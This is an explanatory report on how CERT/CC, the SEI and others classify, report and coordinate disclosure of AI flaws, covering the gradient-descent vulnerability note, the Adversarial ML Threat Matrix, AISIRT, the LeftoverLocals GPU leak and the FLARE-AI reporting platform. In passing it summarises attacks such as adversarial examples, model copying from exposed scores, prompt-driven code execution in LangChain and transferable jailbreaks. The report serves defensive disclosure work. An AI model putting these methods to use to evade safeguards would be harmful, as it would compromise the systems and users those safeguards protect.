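The main reason to assign identifiers is to help people respond to vulnerabilities, and this is where treating an algorithm's flaw as a vulnerability works least well. Automated scanners probably couldn't find vulnerable algorithms, so people might never match the CVE-IDs to deployed systems. Staff who matched them by hand might have no fix to install. At best, owners would learn that they were running more vulnerable systems than they thought, and reconsider whether each was worth the risk. Advice on a trained model could at least be specific, as in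 the example of the uniforms and the infrared cameras.

### The rules and the analysts disagree

CERT/CC can assign CVE-IDs, so the researchers also checked whether the rules would let it assign one to VU#425163. Under the rules, an issue should count as a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy. A maximum acceptable error rate could be such a policy, and an attacker could violate it by repeatedly feeding the model inputs that are normally rare. The rules also call for all affected products to share a single CVE-ID when there is no secure way to use the underlying functionality. Spring and colleagues concluded that the flaw qualified for a CVE-ID.

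Several people at CERT/CC, including some who co-wrote the paper, preferred to treat the flaw as a category of weakness rather than a vulnerability, like the entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of mistakes. The CWE already had an entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle adversarial changes badly. They argued that nobody owns the algorithm, that many models never receive input from an attacker, and that many organizations require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE-ID, which nobody could do here.

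An analogy in the paper supports the dissenters' view. Householder had argued that buildings had no airplane-related vulnerabilities until airplanes were invented. Likewise, stickers on stop signs became a security problem for machine learning only with self-driving cars. On this view, only systems that use gradient descent to protect or control something are vulnerable, not gradient descent itself. The winter hat example in the comments to NIST leads to the same conclusion, since the hat is a security flaw at a guarded door but not in a pharmacy.

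But this objection isn't decisive, because MD5 has a CVE-ID even though it is also harmless in some uses, such as detecting accidental damage to a file. The lack of a fix is the more serious objection, because security teams use CVE-IDs to track what they need to fix, and this entry would stay open indefinitely.

The paper ends without a recommendation on whether to assign the CVE-ID. Its authors called the changes "simultaneously minor and revolutionary". The changes were minor because the rules could stay as they were and the authors expected at most several hundred new identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their view that every trained model is vulnerable, unless analysts grouped many models under one identifier or ignored most of them. The changes were revolutionary because security teams would have to manage flaws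 that nobody knew how to fix, alongside researchers who did not share their vocabulary. The authors thought the two communities should build closer ties whether or not the CVE-ID was assigned.

In *Securing AI*, a policy brief for the Georgetown University research center CSET, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued that demonstrations of machine learning flaws tend to ignore practical obstacles such as gaining access, changing light and redundant sensors. They wanted disclosures to include working exploits more often. This would help with the severity problem, since an analyst could score an attack that works under realistic conditions instead of imagining the worst case. CSET's *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* recommended experiments with extending existing security processes to AI. The SEI researchers had already done something close to this on paper.

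CISA went further and urged AI engineers to track model flaws with something like the CVE system. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* called this a bad recommendation because CVE-IDs already produce too much noise and AI systems do not always give the same output for the same input. The complaint about noise fits what Spring and colleagues expected at report intake. The objection about varying output is weaker, at least for the flaws discussed here, because many classifiers are deterministic and attackers can still fool them.

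### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

A list of attackers' methods avoids several of these difficulties, because each flaw doesn't need an owner or a fix to be covered. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, the nonprofit that leads the CVE program, released one called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The SEI was one of the contributors, and VanHoudnos is listed under it in a MITRE list of contributors. The matrix has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalog of attackers' tactics and techniques, so security analysts can use it without learning a new system.

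The matrix's entries come from attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had checked against working systems. Microsoft reported that attackers combine ordinary methods such as phishing with adversarial machine learning, and that they steal models to evade them later. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* described one of the matrix's case studies, in which two researchers extracted data from Proofpoint's email security product in 2019 and built a copy of its model. An attacker could use such a copy to practice writing emails that the real product would miss.

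Spring told Dark Reading that companies should watch for attacks on the machine learning parts of their systems, even if they didn't develop those parts themselves. He said they should also make sure the wider system can tolerate faults, and that they can do both "without really knowing too much about how the machine learning is working". These are practical ways for a security team to follow the note's advice on defense in depth.

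Spring, VanHoudnos and Householder discussed the matrix and the management of machine learning vulnerabilities in the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) podcast *Managing Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, released on 4 June 2021. According to the SEI's description of the episode, several detailed taxonomies of attacks already existed but none was organized around operational concerns, and the matrix was meant to fill that gap. This is a little unfair to an earlier taxonomy by Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, which the 2020 paper credited with covering failures in deployed systems and trying to give incident responders and software developers a common vocabulary.

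The matrix had a gap similar to the vulnerability note's. MITRE's *Things to keep in mind before you use the framework* described it as a first attempt that covered only known attacks and prescribed no definitive defenses. An analyst could use the matrix to recognize an attack on a classifier, but would still have to work out how to stop it.

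## How did the research reach CERT's incident response and vulnerability notes?

The SEI announced its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in November 2023, more than three years after CERT/CC published its note on gradient descent. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team would respond to threats and security incidents involving AI, and lead research on analyzing incidents and reducing vulnerabilities. It would cover all kinds of AI systems, especially those in critical infrastructure, including defense and national security.

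Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, and Gregory Touhill, the director of CERT, described the team at the 2024 RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting. It became partly operational in August 2023 and fully operational that October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It works with sponsors in the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, an interview with Touhill. McIlvenny is also CERT's director of threat analysis, so AISIRT has a clearer connection to CERT than much of the SEI's adversarial machine learning research does.

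AISIRT has four parts: a group that responds to incidents, a set of tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a service that monitors threats to AI. McIlvenny expected at least 20 percent of this structure to change. People who find a flaw in an AI system report it on the same CERT/CC website as any other software flaw, since AISIRT has no separate reporting channel.

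### Links to the earlier research

The best evidence of a link is shared authorship. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 SEI report called *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Its nine authors include McIlvenny, the head of AISIRT, along with Allen Householder and Nathan VanHoudnos, who had co-written the note on gradient descent and had asked in 2020 how CERT/CC might handle AI vulnerabilities. VanHoudnos also co-wrote *Protecting AI from the Outside In*, an SEI post on lessons from handling such vulnerabilities. Writing with McIlvenny doesn't make either of them a member of AISIRT.

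AISIRT's scope also fits the earlier work. McIlvenny told the conference that "vulnerabilities" included traditional software vulnerabilities, weaknesses that adversarial machine learning exploits, and flaws that allow joint cyber and AI attacks. The description of the Software Engineering Institute's 2024 podcast with McIlvenny, *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT*, lists the same three categories. In 2020, several people at CERT/CC preferred to treat the gradient descent flaw as a type of weakness rather than a vulnerability. AISIRT accepts such flaws under either label, but this doesn't settle whether each should get a CVE-ID.

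A third link is the definition of an AI flaw, whose wording probably comes from CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues, including McIlvenny and Gregory Strom of CERT, built FLARE-AI, a platform for reporting AI flaws. They define a flaw as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that makes it possible to violate a written or unwritten policy. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which appears in the slides for *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, is almost the same, except that the policy has to be about security. The FLARE-AI definition also covers safety and other undesirable effects. Longpre and colleagues credit other papers for the definition. Their reference list includes the 2024 SEI report and the 2025 red-teaming paper that VanHoudnos co-wrote, but not the 2020 paper on CVE-IDs.

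VanHoudnos's work on counter AI, or the "Train, but Verify" project, may also have influenced AISIRT, but the founding announcement doesn't mention either. It credits the SEI's experience with threat modeling and vulnerability coordination.

### Eight lessons from the first months

McIlvenny and Touhill presented eight lessons from running the team. Infosecurity Magazine printed them as single sentences, but Touhill's interview and other published work help explain what they mean in practice:

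- **AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities.** Touhill's reasoning was that AI models and frameworks are still software. CERT had received reports of attacks on supply chains, algorithms, hardware and software, much like the attacks of the previous 30 years.
- **Vulnerabilities occur throughout the system.** LeftoverLocals, a leak that researchers reported in 2023, was in graphics processors rather than in any model.
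- **Cybersecurity processes are mature and should evolve to support AI.** AISIRT took its structure and rules of engagement from ordinary incident response teams.
- **AI systems differ from traditional IT.** Touhill thought the similarities were much greater, and that the main difference was scale. One AI system may run on several companies' clouds and use far more data and computing power than ordinary software.
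- **Complexity makes diagnosis harder.** A system may combine several programming languages, which, according to Touhill, makes it extremely difficult to tell an attack from a defect.
- **The tools for finding vulnerabilities aren't there yet.** The researchers who found LeftoverLocals noted that very few tools can analyze compiled programs for graphics processors.
- **AI developers need training in secure development.** Touhill called some of the reported problems "self-inflicted wounds", the result of neglecting good engineering in a race to market.
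- **Red teams should test AI systems throughout development.** VanHoudnos and colleagues had given similar advice in 2022. That is weak evidence of influence, since it is common advice in software security.

Touhill also told Federal News Network that investigators can never quite replicate a failure in generative AI, because the model keeps learning and its data keep changing. That is overstated, since many deployed models don't learn from each conversation, but Longpre and colleagues describe a similar problem with models used over the internet. Users often can't see which version they are using, and once the vendor has fixed a flaw, people outside the company may be unable to reproduce it. Developers told Longpre's group that a useful report needs to include the model, its version, how the person accessed it and where they were. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name,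 or one for the name and an open text box for everything else.

### LeftoverLocals, from report to publication

LeftoverLocals shows how CERT/CC handles a report that affects many companies. The security firm Trail of Bits found this data leak in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculations in modern AI. Programs on a GPU keep temporary data in a fast region called local memory. On the affected chips, this data could remain there after a program finished, and another program on the same GPU could read it.

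The researchers tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. According to *LeftoverLocals*, a paper on the discovery, the attacker's program recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran it. Over about 33 runs during one query to the model, it recovered 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision.

Anybody can report a flaw through CERT/CC's online form. Longpre and colleagues compared it with 11 other systems for reporting AI flaws. The form has 23 to 29 fields, 13 of them required. Of the 12 systems, it is one of three that allow anonymous reports, and only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public. Coordinators consider this question critical because the answer affects which reports they need to handle first.

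Much of the evidence for CERT/CC's analysis came from the researchers who found the leak. Its note credited Trail of Bits with identifying the vulnerable AMD, Apple and Qualcomm platforms and quoted one of the researchers, Tyler Sorensen. He warned that the leak might affect many machine learning systems because neural networks use local memory heavily.

CERT/CC began contacting vendors on 11 September 2023, according to SC Media. AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination Technologies had affected chips, while NVIDIA and Arm confirmed theirs were safe. Intel did not respond, but the researchers tested at least one of its GPUs and found no leak.

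The researchers published their account, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals*, on 16 January 2024, about 18 weeks after vendor contact began. The CERT Coordination Center's note on the flaw is VU#446598, *GPU kernel implementations susceptible to memory leak*, and its CVE-ID is CVE-2023-4969. In *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD rated the flaw medium severity. AMD created a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears its registers between them, and planned to release it from March 2024.

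Users of unpatched GPUs could change each program to overwrite its local memory with zeros before finishing, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, might remove that step because nothing used the zeros later. The lack of tools would make it hard for users to check whether the step was still there.

AISIRT staff may have worked on the case, since AISIRT was partly operational when CERT/CC contacted the vendors, and McIlvenny and Touhill mentioned GPU memory leaks in their talk. But the researchers credit only CERT/CC. It is also unclear from LeftoverLocals alone how typical such cases are. In the interview, Touhill mentioned "numerous reports" of AI incidents but gave no number, and said all of them were still under embargo.

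### Conventional bugs and flaws in learned behavior

LeftoverLocals is a conventional bug, even though it exposes a model's answers. The chips failed to keep one program's data from another, which would be a flaw even if neither program used AI. It had identifiable vendors, a CVE-ID and a fix, while the flaw in VU#425163 had none of these. Both notes concern problems that appear in many companies' products, so no single company could deal with either one alone.

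Other flaws are harder to classify. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE-IDs related to machine learning. This must be a narrow count, since LeftoverLocals has one and so does a coding mistake in the TensorFlow library, but the two make a useful comparison:

- CVE-2023-29374 is for LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. One of its components ran code that the model had written, so an attacker who could influence the model's input could run commands on the computer. The model's behavior is part of the attack, but the mistake is in the software. Programmers can fix it by not running untrusted code.
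- CVE-2019-20634 is for Proofpoint's email security product, whose model two researchers had copied. Proofpoint revealed the model's scores in email headers, and the researchers used those scores to train their copy. The vendor can hide the scores, which makes copying harder, but anyone who can send emails and see which ones get through still learns something about the model.

Jailbreaks, which make a language model ignore its safety rules, are the attacks that most resemble the 2020 flaw. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson on "universal and transferable" jailbreaks. A transferable attack works on models other than those the attacker used to develop it, which is what the last step of the SEI's counter AI procedure tests for. As with gradient descent, the weakness comes from how the models learn, and nobody can remove it by correcting a line of code.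 But unlike gradient descent, which has no owner, each jailbroken model has a developer who can retrain it, add a filter or suspend a service. CERT/CC would therefore know whom to contact, even if none of the developers had a complete fix.

### FLARE-AI

A person who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms. Many AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they didn't know which reporting systems existed, and even more had not heard of CERT/CC. There is little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with their competitors. CERT/CC can already contact several vendors about one report, but only if someone sends it the report.

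FLARE-AI grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI, where McIlvenny spoke. She and 33 others wrote the resulting paper. According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), they proposed a standard report form, rewards for reporting flaws, and legal protection for researchers acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including two people from CERT/CC, and built FLARE-AI.

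The form begins with three questions. One asks whether the report involves child sexual abuse material; if so, the platform blocks the normal submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be illegal. The other two ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers determine the type of report:

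| | Someone could misuse the flaw | Misuse is not a concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has happened** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

This means the person reporting the flaw has to answer the question of security policy. The winter hat problem from the SEI's comments to NIST would count as a vulnerability at the guarded door, but at most as a hazard in the pharmacy.

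Only six fields are required, and more questions appear when relevant, up to about 30 in all. The platform then produces a report in a standard format that other programs can read. It doesn't need to store the report, and the person can download it or choose who should receive it. If the report names a model, the platform adds the model's developer and other relevant organizations as recipients.

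Reports for CERT/CC go to VINCE, its platform for receiving reports and coordinating with vendors. Strom built the connection, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC and AISIRT staff review each report and, if they think it is justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE-ID or publish a vulnerability note. McIlvenny expects this to help find weaknesses that several companies share, since someone who spots a problem in one model usually doesn't check other companies' models.

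Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team used their feedback to improve the form. Easier reporting could also create work for recipients. A report with six completed fields may lack details that CERT/CC's own form requires, and staff would have to ask for them.

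### Flaws that vulnerability disclosure leaves out

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that vulnerability disclosure is too narrow for AI. The CVE program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose a hiring model consistently ranks women below equally qualified men. Nobody has attacked it, no secrets have leaked and the service is running normally, so the problem could easily fall outside this definition.

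An earlier version of their paper, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), defines a flaw as any unexpected behavior outside the model's stated intent and scope. Under their proposal, developers would publish an extended model card, a document that describes what the model is for. People could then report behavior that contradicts the card. An automated process would verify the reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

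This would often require statistics rather than a single example. If a model card says that a model gives biased answers to no more than 1 percent of a certain kind of question, one biased answer doesn't disprove the claim. But if a tester finds six in 200 randomly chosen questions, the claim is probably false, because a model within the limit would give that many less than 2 percent of the time. The organizers of a red-teaming event at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, tried this approach. Participants received model cards, submitted statistical reports and could take disputes to a panel. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell acknowledged that the paper had not discussed the proposal's drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested the proposal.

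The objection is only partly right about CERT/CC, whose definition is broader than the CVE program's. That definition still applies only to security policies, so it probably wouldn't cover the hiring model. FLARE-AI accepts reports about such models and can send them to an incident database, but it doesn't oblige CERT/CC to act on them.

The proposed alternative has gaps too. A developer could avoid many reports by describing the model's purpose vaguely, which is one reason the independent panel matters. The word "unexpected" is also awkward, because by 2024 researchers in the field already expected small changes to an image to fool a classifier.

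Researchers disagree about how much AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues see a growing disconnect between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security. CSET likewise called machine learning vulnerabilities "often fundamentally different" from ordinary ones. Touhill considers the similarities much greater, a view that is more convincing for leaks and coding mistakes than for biased or harmful answers.

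### What AI vendors accept

Whatever CERT/CC decides to coordinate, it needs vendors who are willing to receive reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 96 of them, or 36 percent, had no disclosure policy. Only 48 had policies that mentioned AI flaws. Those policies accepted some types of report much more often than others:

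| Type of report | Share in scope |
|---|---|
| Violations of ordinary security goals, such as unauthorized access to data | 91% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model reads) | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 17% |

The 80 percent figure for adversarial examples, the flaw in VU#425163, applies to only a small group of vendors. Even if all 48 policies had addressed adversarial examples, fewer than 40 of the 264 vendors would, at that rate, have agreed in writing to accept such reports. A vendor that accepts a report may still be unable to fix the flaw.

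Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups. The 46 proactive vendors, typically model developers, explained which AI reports they wanted. Another 115 were silent about AI, and 103 were restrictive, meaning that they rejected AI reports or had no way to receive any. These figures come from written policies, so a silent vendor might still respond well to a report about its model. But they also cite researchers who told several companies about an attack that used invisible changes to text, and most of the model providers did not fix it at the time.

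The findings support much of what Cattell and colleagues say. Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 public incidents involving these vendors. Most concerned content safety, while the vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The vendors were therefore least willing to receive reports about the kind of problem that most often became public.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes further obstacles for people who report jailbreaks. Some developers require them to sign broad confidentiality agreements, and developers judge the severity of reports by standards they don't explain. The article proposes that developers first open public reporting channels and publish those standards. Later, an independent clearinghouse would evaluate jailbreaks and notify every affected company. Carnegie Mellon University sees CERT/CC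 and FLARE-AI as possible parts of a similar system, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that recent federal initiatives have called for. CERT/CC already has much of what this work requires, but it can't make a company fix a jailbreak that the company's own policy excludes. It can still publish a note to warn users, as it did in 2020 for a flaw that no vendor could fix.
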